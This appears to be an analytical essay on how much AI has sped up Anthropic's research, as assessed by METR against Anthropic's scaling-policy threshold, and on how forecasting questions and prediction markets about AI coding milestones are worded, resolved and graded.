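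Most of the team supported the conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. That conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, this interval implies about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled.

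That calculation is too simple, because the interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the effect of which models METR included or how the index spaces out its scores. Suppose three models, a year apart, score 100, 115 and 145. The gain in the second year is 30 points, double the gain in the first. But the third model's score depends on how much harder the hardest tasks are assumed to be, because solving those tasks is what distinguishes it from the other two. Under a different assumption it might score 132, and the second year's gain would be about 1.1 times the first. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

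The index also leaves out much of what researchers do. Its tasks have clear instructions and gradable answers, while a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and what to try when the result is ambiguous. A model could improve quickly at the index's tasks but slowly at making these decisions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, a broader claim than METR's conclusion.

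Despite these limits, the index has advantages over a line count. Nobody can raise it by writing longer code, and a tool that employees build and never use doesn't affect it. It also reflects bottlenecks that a count of merged lines misses. If code waits a month for review, for example, the next model arrives later and the measured pace falls. But a line count needs no theory of what would have happened otherwise, and anyone with access to the repository can repeat it.

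### Which baseline to use

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also noted that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could also exaggerate the later rise.

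After the assessment came out, nostalgebraist raised a related objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. The best models overall began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when companies started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not change in 2024 but doubled in a similar way in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

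Suppose one lab goes from 7 points a year to 14 in 2024, and another goes from 8 to 16 in 2025. The second lab has doubled its own pace, but it is only 14% faster than the fastest rate any lab had sustained before. Cotra's paraphrase of the policy doesn't specify whether the baseline is Anthropic's own progress or everyone's.

The baseline can also be too high. The policy calls for a period before AI contributed much, but METR's baseline period ended in October 2025, when, by Greenblatt's estimate, AI was already writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. If AI sped up progress by an average of 5% during that period, removing its effect from the baseline would raise the ratio of the index's current pace to its baseline pace from 1.9 to 2.0.

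It is also unclear whether the new pace will last. In his account of METR's assessment, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos models and then returned to its usual pace. A single jump can look like acceleration for a while. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and a new type of model adds 10 points once, the index rises 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, but may rise only 15 the next year.

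METR found a lasting change more plausible after seeing scores for newer, unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different selections of models and agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. On that reading, Anthropic's research has sped up but hasn't yet doubled its sustained pace.

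### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic had noticed faster progress by April 2026. The user andsoitis posted a passage on a discussion site that apparently comes from the company's assessment of a new model that month. It attributes the faster progress to "specific human research advances" made without much help from the models of the time. Under the policy's second condition, progress of that kind doesn't count toward the threshold.

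METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share of the current acceleration was a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but the chips that researchers use for experiments could still have played a large role, as Tadepalli argued.

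METR's guess partly answers nostalgebraist, because METR also thinks that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. A one-time gain from reasoning models could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have sustained it as that gain ran out. The graph would look the same if reasoning models were responsible throughout. Only evidence from inside the company could distinguish these explanations, and METR's reasons for favouring AI are redacted.

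Even if the 80% is right, it is unclear how to apply it. If it applies to the increase, then at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and other causes for 0.18, so the company would be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace without AI.

| What has to double | Result at METR's estimate | Overall pace needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace now, compared with the old pace | 1.90 | 2.00 |
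| The old pace plus only the increase due to AI | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| The pace now, compared with the pace now without AI | 1.61 | 2.67 |

Cotra's paraphrase fits the first reading because it requires the pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause. On that basis, she concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The August statement, as Benzinga reported it, fits the third reading because it compared the company's research with what the company would have done without AI. Anthropic could therefore have been close to a doubling in one sense and well short of it in the other.

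### Who can check the evidence

Anthropic wrote the definition, holds the data and decides whether it has reached the threshold. It let METR choose its own methods and reach its own conclusions, but kept the right to redact and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

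Publishing everything might not end the dispute, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but it would at least let other people debate them. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see the full report, and he supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. That would let outsiders assess the evidence without giving it to competitors, if Congress kept it confidential.

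Anthropic has conflicting incentives when it judges whether it has reached the threshold. Reaching a safety threshold invites calls for restrictions, so the company has a reason to find that it hasn't. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for its share sale as making AI-driven research the core of its business plan and warning that the company would lose to rivals without it. Investors who accept that plan would be glad to hear of a doubling. Anthropic has also disclosed unfavorable information about itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Mowshowitz writes that some of the disclosures were alarming and that the company didn't have to make them.

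Fixing the baseline, index and attribution method before anyone knows the result would help guard against these pressures. Otherwise, the company can choose among estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 after seeing them.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have set similar thresholds with different numbers. The table compares Anthropic's threshold with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

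| Company | Required pace | Baseline | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast, observed or expected | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | AI is a plausible cause |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Five times as fast for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Substantially faster | Historical rates | Developers have used AI to speed up their work |

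OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies that the original took about 20. At 1.9 times the old pace, the same improvement would take between ten and eleven weeks, so Anthropic's measured acceleration would fall far short of OpenAI's figure. Under OpenAI's framework, a company could also reach the same level by building a research agent better than any human scientist, even if its measured pace had not yet changed.

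OpenAI also has a lower level, called "High", which is closer to a measure of researcher uplift. A model reaches this level if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Applying that standard doesn't require a baseline for the pace of progress, but someone has to judge how much such an assistant would help.

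Google DeepMind's wording is the hardest to apply, because it gives neither a number nor a period. An earlier version, from February 2025, gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Without that example, two people could agree that progress was 1.5 times as fast as before and still disagree about whether it had accelerated "substantially".

### Deciding before the measurement is settled

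In early November Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

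Zinner sees no contradiction, because the system card assesses one released model while the filing relies on a forecast of Anthropic's future progress. That is right, but it reveals a problem with checking the threshold one model at a time. Measuring pace requires comparing models over time, so testing a single model can show how capable it is but not whether the pace of progress has doubled.

The argument for acting on an expected doubling is that the measured pace always lags behind the real one. Suppose a company finishes a model every two months and needs five models to be sure that a trend has become steeper, which takes ten months. If the pace really has doubled, its models have improved in that time as much as they once did in 20 months, and the company has only just started to prepare. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck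 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the pace may keep rising while the company waits.

A company doesn't need to be sure of a doubling for early action to make sense. If p is the probability that the pace has doubled or soon will, C is the cost of preparing early, and L is the loss from preparing too late, then it should act when

p × L > C

If being late would be five times as bad as preparing early, the company should act at any probability above 20%. The index alone suggests a probability of about 40% that the pace has already doubled. That figure is rough, but the decision would be the same at 25%.

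The main weakness of such a rule is that outsiders can't check what a company expects. The company can delay reaching the threshold by expecting less progress, and nobody can prove it wrong at the time. The July wording includes expected progress, so Anthropic's private estimate of just under 2 in August arguably already met the threshold, but its public statement described the pace of research at that moment. To make the expectation testable, the company would have to publish a forecast with its decision, such as a 70% chance that its index will rise by at least 30 points in the next twelve months. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with the scores a year later, if the company kept the index unchanged and disclosed the results for its unreleased models.

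## How forecasting questions about AI coding are written and resolved

A forecast is easiest to check if someone wrote down in advance what would count as success. Nobody did this for Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, so its graders have never agreed on whether it came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed, while Amodei maintained that it had come true within Anthropic.

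Other forecasters write definitions first. Some need them for models of AI progress, and others for prediction markets, where people bet on a question and someone must later decide who won.

### The superhuman coder and its successors

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The scenario's main coding milestone is the "superhuman coder", which arrives in March 2027.

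*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets two conditions for an AI to count as a superhuman coder. Using 5% of its computing power, a company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must also finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Deciding which experiments to run doesn't count as coding.

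At a company with 200 research engineers, the definition requires 6,000 agents that together could do as much coding as 180,000 copies of the best engineer. These numbers are exact, but to check them the company would have to time its best engineer and its agents on the same tasks. Outsiders couldn't see the results, and the definition doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met. It would therefore be a poor basis for a bet, though it is good enough for a model, which requires only a rough estimate of when research would speed up.

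The forecast also uses line counts. One of its steps towards a superhuman coder is an AI that can handle projects that involve changing more than 20,000 lines in a code base of over 500,000. An agent that did the same project by changing 5,000 lines would be better, but the project would no longer fit the description.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) made the "Automated Coder" its main coding milestone. This is an AI that, working alone, would be as productive as a company's human coders working without AI. The milestone is much less demanding than one that requires an AI to be many times more productive than those coders. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

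The April wording is easier to understand, but it could give a different date. If the AI alone would produce 90% as much as the engineers alone, at a third of the cost, the company might prefer the AI even though it isn't yet as productive. Companies are unlikely to face this choice, so a judge would have to ask managers what they would do.

By November the group was focusing on a third milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI.

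| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The dates alone don't show how far these views moved, because the milestones also changed. Between the first two rows, the forecasts became later even though the milestone became easier. In the last row, the date is earlier even though the milestone is harder than an Automated Coder.

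The forecasts are also conditional. In August the group decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and governments or companies have slowed AI down somewhat, a grader will have to decide whether the slowdown was substantial before marking the forecast wrong.

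### How the starting figure moves the date

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain why they no longer wanted to rely on METR's time horizons alone. It is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their favourite alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. In the simplest version, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

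months until Automated Coder = D × log₂((T − 1) / (U − 1))

Here U is the uplift today, T is the uplift when an Automated Coder arrives, and D is the doubling time of U − 1. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U, 20 for T and five months for D. U − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes only U.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
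|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo thought possible, from METR's second trial | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Average answer in Anthropic's staff survey | Autumn 2027 |

The dates differ by more than two and a half years because people disagree about how much AI helps today. A milestone defined by uplift has a clearer meaning than one defined by a time horizon, but the AI Futures Project concedes that time horizons are easier to measure.

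### Two disputed markets

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the person who writes a question usually decides how it resolves. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* was about an AI that could go through "the full 'just out of undergrad' coding loop". Given a task in ordinary language, the AI had to edit the code, write tests, submit a pull request, and go back and forth with managers about requirements. The criteria didn't specify how well or how often it had to do this, or what evidence would resolve the question.

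Traders noticed the gap early. One pointed out that someone could already build a poor version of such an AI. The creator replied that the AI had to be as good as an entry-level coder, and that the simplest evidence would be technology companies using AI for such work. In 2025 another trader said existing AIs could already do the job, though not very well, and the creator answered that they couldn't replace entry-level coders.

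An automatic summary then turned this remark into an added criterion that models "available at the time of resolution" couldn't count as fully replacing entry-level coders. Taken literally, this made it impossible for the question to resolve yes, since an AI that doesn't exist yet can't qualify either.

The creator resolved the question as no on January 6, 2026, explaining that it still wasn't useful to hand Claude Code a junior developer's work and just review the result. A trader objected that the criteria didn't include this test, and that three chatbots had favoured a yes. The creator replied that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification, and that the market price was consistent with the decision.

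The trader was right that the test was new. The market price is also weak support for a resolution, because traders bet partly on what they expect the creator to decide. But a yes wasn't clearly correct either. Another trader had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a project that, in that trader's view, any junior developer worth hiring could do easily. The objecting trader thought that at most 80% of recent graduates could have done it. The two disagreed about how good an entry-level coder is, which the question should have specified.

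Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us* had more detailed criteria. It required an agent to take a description of a change, about a paragraph long, from the creator, James Grugett, and open a pull request that needed only a few comments before merging. The whole process had to take less than 30 minutes and work "fairly reliably".

Before the market closed, the largest holder of yes shares, who worked at Manifold, offered to run some tests. A trader who had bet on no asked for someone more neutral. Grugett then gave Claude Code one task from his own start-up. Claude Code completed it, and Grugett resolved the market as yes in July 2025. When a trader complained that the task sounded more like a code snippet than a feature, Grugett agreed that the answer wasn't obvious and that someone could argue for either resolution.

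Other people's trials supported resolving the question as yes. In one, an agent changed about 200 lines across nine files to let moderators delete spam. But Grugett's single trial was weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds half the time has a 50% chance of passing it. If the criteria had required at least eight successes on ten features chosen beforehand, that agent would have had about a 5% chance of passing, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would have had a 93% chance.

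### The pilot study on a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast.

The exact question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least as much as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The study defines growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which computing power would have to increase for the older model's algorithms to match the newer model. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold.

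No one can directly measure growth in effective compute over six years. At Anthropic's estimate of 35-fold growth a year, the total is about 1.8 billion-fold, and nobody can train an old model with that much more computing power to see how well it performs. The study instead relies on a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other evidence to compare the models' economic value.

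The two-year period also makes the threshold harder to meet than "three times as fast" suggests. If progress were only twice as fast in 2027, it would have to be four times as fast in 2028 for the two years to qualify.

| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

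The second row suggests that month-long projects would be a useful milestone, because learning that AI could do them would bring the two groups much closer to agreement. But METR warns that the sample was small and that participants sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

Participants also seem to have interpreted the question differently, despite its careful wording. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split. This could explain part of their disagreement about possible consequences, such as a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year.

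METR later found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but this doesn't settle the question, because the finding covers one company and uses a different measure and baseline. The pilot's deadline is also two years away.

### How AI 2027 has scored

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The estimate depends on how the predictions are combined. The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction, whereas averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result.

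The score also depends on what each prediction is compared with. The scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real GitHub issues, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, up from 72%. The models reached 88% of the predicted level but made only 19% of the predicted gain. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error. Readers who relied on the graph would reasonably grade the forecast lower.

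Uplift was the hardest to grade. The AI Futures Project had estimated its starting value before METR's 2025 trial found a slowdown, and later lowered that estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.2 and predicts 1.4 in a year, then learns that it was really 1.0 and has risen to 1.2. Uplift grew by the predicted amount, but measured from the original estimate it seems not to have moved. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said its grade for uplift was therefore arguably too harsh. A discussion at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, concerned whether a figure of 17% in the grading referred to the level of uplift or to its pace.

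Predictions made in words were easier to pass than numerical ones. The group judged most of them to be on pace, including one that companies would update models "frequently". A reader gave that prediction a B or B-minus because the scenario had never defined "frequently". The group did acknowledge some misses. For example, it had predicted that the top company would lead by three to nine months, and it now put the lead at zero to two months.

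By August the group's estimate had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise may have occurred because the group no longer graded older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The group also doubted the survey it had chosen to track public attention to AI, which showed no increase even though AI seemed much more prominent to the group than a year earlier.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Their own model was less than three months old, and even its most aggressive version put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The 2025 scenario was therefore more accurate on this point than the more sophisticated model that replaced it.

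The forecasting company FutureSearch provides a partly independent view. Its forecasters studied the original models and predicted that superhuman coders would arrive later, with a median of 2033. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

### Clean questions and meaningful ones

Some questions leave a judge almost nothing to decide. Manifold's *Will SotA on PaperBench (Code-Dev) surpass 75% in 2025?* specifies the benchmark, in which AI reproduces published research, along with its version, the score and the deadline to the minute. It also allows about two weeks for late reports. One trader rightly called it easy to measure. The trader also called it probably the question closest to whether AI progress would suddenly take off, which is doubtful because reproducing a finished paper doesn't require deciding what is worth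 researching.

Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*, about coding ability by January 2027, is at the other extreme. A trader worried that it would probably resolve as yes even without an explosion in AI progress. The creator then explained that the AI would have to replace any human developer in all their technical work, including design, setting priorities and repairing live systems. The trader thought this was the right decision but not what the written criteria had implied. The clarification made the question more meaningful but disadvantaged anyone who had bet based on the earlier wording.

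Even a careful creator may find it hard to write only questions that can be resolved accurately. Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* promises to avoid questions that nobody can resolve accurately, but one of its options is whether the "mainstream narrative" about AI has shifted.

A list of examples is a useful compromise. Manifold's *AI for AI 1* (2024), on when AI will match an intern in machine-learning engineering, lists tasks the AI has to do, such as turning a paper into a rough working program and comparing two models, and tasks it doesn't have to do, such as inventing new algorithms. The creator allowed one month for changing the criteria in response to feedback. The examples narrow the range of answers that a reasonable judge could give, though the question still requires judgment.

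### A usable question about 90 percent of code

The table gives one way to specify the hypothetical question "Will AI write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges between April and June 2027?"

| Clause | Wording | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All code merged into repositories that Anthropic uses to build products or train models, except training data and code that models write during their own training | Someone answers for a favourable team, or training data swamps everything else |
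| Counting rule | Physical lines of program code added or changed in the period and still there at the end, without blanks, comments, copied libraries, data files or the output of conventional code generators; at most 5,000 lines from any one change | An agent reaches 90% by producing huge files, or one line counts ten times because someone kept rewriting it |
| Attribution rule | A line is AI's if the merged version matches what the AI wrote, apart from spacing; if a person altered it, it is the person's | Lines that AI merely "assisted" count as written by AI |
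| Period | One total for April 1 to June 30, 2027 | A record day stands in for a whole quarter |
| Data source | The repositories' history, matched with logs from the AI tools | An executive's guess in an interview settles the question |
| Resolver | An outside evaluator with access to the records, named before the question opens, whose staff may not bet on it | The company or a trader decides its own case |
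| If the data stop | The question is void if the evaluator hasn't obtained the records by December 31, 2027 | People treat missing evidence as a no |

The population clause follows Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who left out the same two kinds of machine-made text. He thinks the prediction would be clearest if graders excluded code from the teams that make training data and practice environments for models, and counted all other merged code. Graders would then have fewer files to classify, but would miss any ordinary code those teams write.

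The attribution rule is deliberately strict. If a programmer renames one variable in a line written by AI, the whole line counts as the programmer's, so the rule will tend to understate AI's share. Partial credit would be fairer, but someone would have to decide how much of each line is AI's.

Gaps in the logs are a bigger problem. Suppose Anthropic merges 1,000,000 eligible lines, and the logs attribute 860,000 to AI and 90,000 to people. The other 50,000 have no clear origin. AI's share is 86% if people wrote them all and 91% if AI did, so the logs alone can't resolve the question. AI must have written 40,000 of the 50,000, or 80%, to reach the 90% threshold. The evaluator could trace the origin of a random sample of 400 of these lines. If AI wrote 90% of the sample, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the question resolves yes. The question should describe this procedure in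 advance, because choosing it afterwards would risk another dispute.

The resolver clause prevents a conflict of interest. Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* was about whether AI could survive and copy itself in the wild. It would have resolved as yes if Amodei or one of three AI companies claimed that AI could do this. A trader wrote that the condition about Amodei was the only reason not to bet the price down to zero.

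The sources used to resolve a forecasting question can stop being available. Google no longer considers its own AI code share relevant, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would practically give up measuring time horizons by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time.

Voiding the question is fair to traders, but it changes what the forecast means. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI's share will reach 90%. The forecaster also thinks Anthropic will release the records with a probability of 50% if it does and 90% if it doesn't, perhaps because a share near 100% no longer interests anyone. Then

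P(yes, given that the records come out) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 45%

The forecaster should therefore enter 45%, and readers may mistake this for the chance that AI will write 90% of the code. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* takes a different approach. If no result comes out, the question resolves to the creator's own probability, and the creator promises not to trade. This always produces an answer, but traders are betting partly on one person's opinion.

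### A companion question about output

The first question wouldn't measure how much more the engineers get done, so it could be paired with a second: "Will Anthropic's engineers deliver at least twice as much value per person in the same quarter as in the second quarter of 2024?" Three outside engineers would score a random sample of finished projects from both quarters for their worth to users, without knowing the dates. Each quarter's total value, estimated from the sample, would then be divided by the number of engineers in that quarter.

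This would be slower and less certain. Judges could probably guess which projects were recent, and they might disagree about what a research tool is worth. It would be easier to have AI models estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, as Epoch AI did for Codex. But such estimates measure effort instead of value, which is the problem the companion is meant to solve.

Two forecasters can agree on the first question and disagree on the companion question. Suppose a typical project took 40 hours in 2024, and both expect AI to write 95% of the code.

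| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AI code share | 95% | 95% |
| Writing and checking code (20 hours in 2024) | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Design, meetings and other work (20 hours in 2024) | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| Whole project (40 hours in 2024) | 16 hours | 28 hours |
| Expected gain in output | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |

Both might give a 90% chance to the first question, about AI's share of the code, while A gives the companion question 75% and B gives it 10%. They disagree about checking and about all the work outside the code, which the first question alone would not have shown.

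### Panels, audits and several indicators

A forecaster can follow many measures at once. A 2025 survey by AI Digest, which Epoch AI helped analyse, asked people to predict several signs of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Checking only one of these measures would have made the respondents look too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI, depending on which one was checked. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also proposes several indicators for the automation of AI research.

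Deciding how to combine these measures is difficult. In August the AI Futures Project found that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. METR's report surprised them three months later, despite the earlier agreement between the three measures.

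Expert panels help when judges make independent mistakes. If each judge has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Panels help much less when the question is poorly worded. A panel judging the question about entry-level coders would still have had to decide whether the AI needed to be useful or only able to go through the steps, and three judges could all have misread what the creator meant. Panels work best if the members see the question before it opens and say which cases they would find hard to judge.

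Audits provide better evidence but are more demanding, and METR's assessment of Anthropic required both staff time and secrecy. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. An audit of AI's share of merged code should be easier, because the evaluator could publish one percentage and the method without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

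Forecasters can also state in advance, with almost no effort, how each result would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect advanced AI sooner if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it doubled or less. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a similar approach to a much vaguer prediction, working out what progress up to 2027 would be needed for the prediction to be likely.

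For the two questions about Anthropic, a forecaster might publish this table before the quarter begins:

| | Output per engineer at least doubles | Output per engineer less than doubles |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes at least 90% of merged lines | AI is probably speeding up much more than typing; expect faster research if computing power allows | Review, other work or low-value code is limiting the gain; don't shorten forecasts because of the share alone |
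| AI writes less than 90% of merged lines | AI may be helping mainly with design, testing or review; stop using the share as a guide to progress | AI has changed the work less than expected; lengthen forecasts |

A forecaster who has published the top right cell can't later present a 90% share as proof that engineers have become twice as productive.
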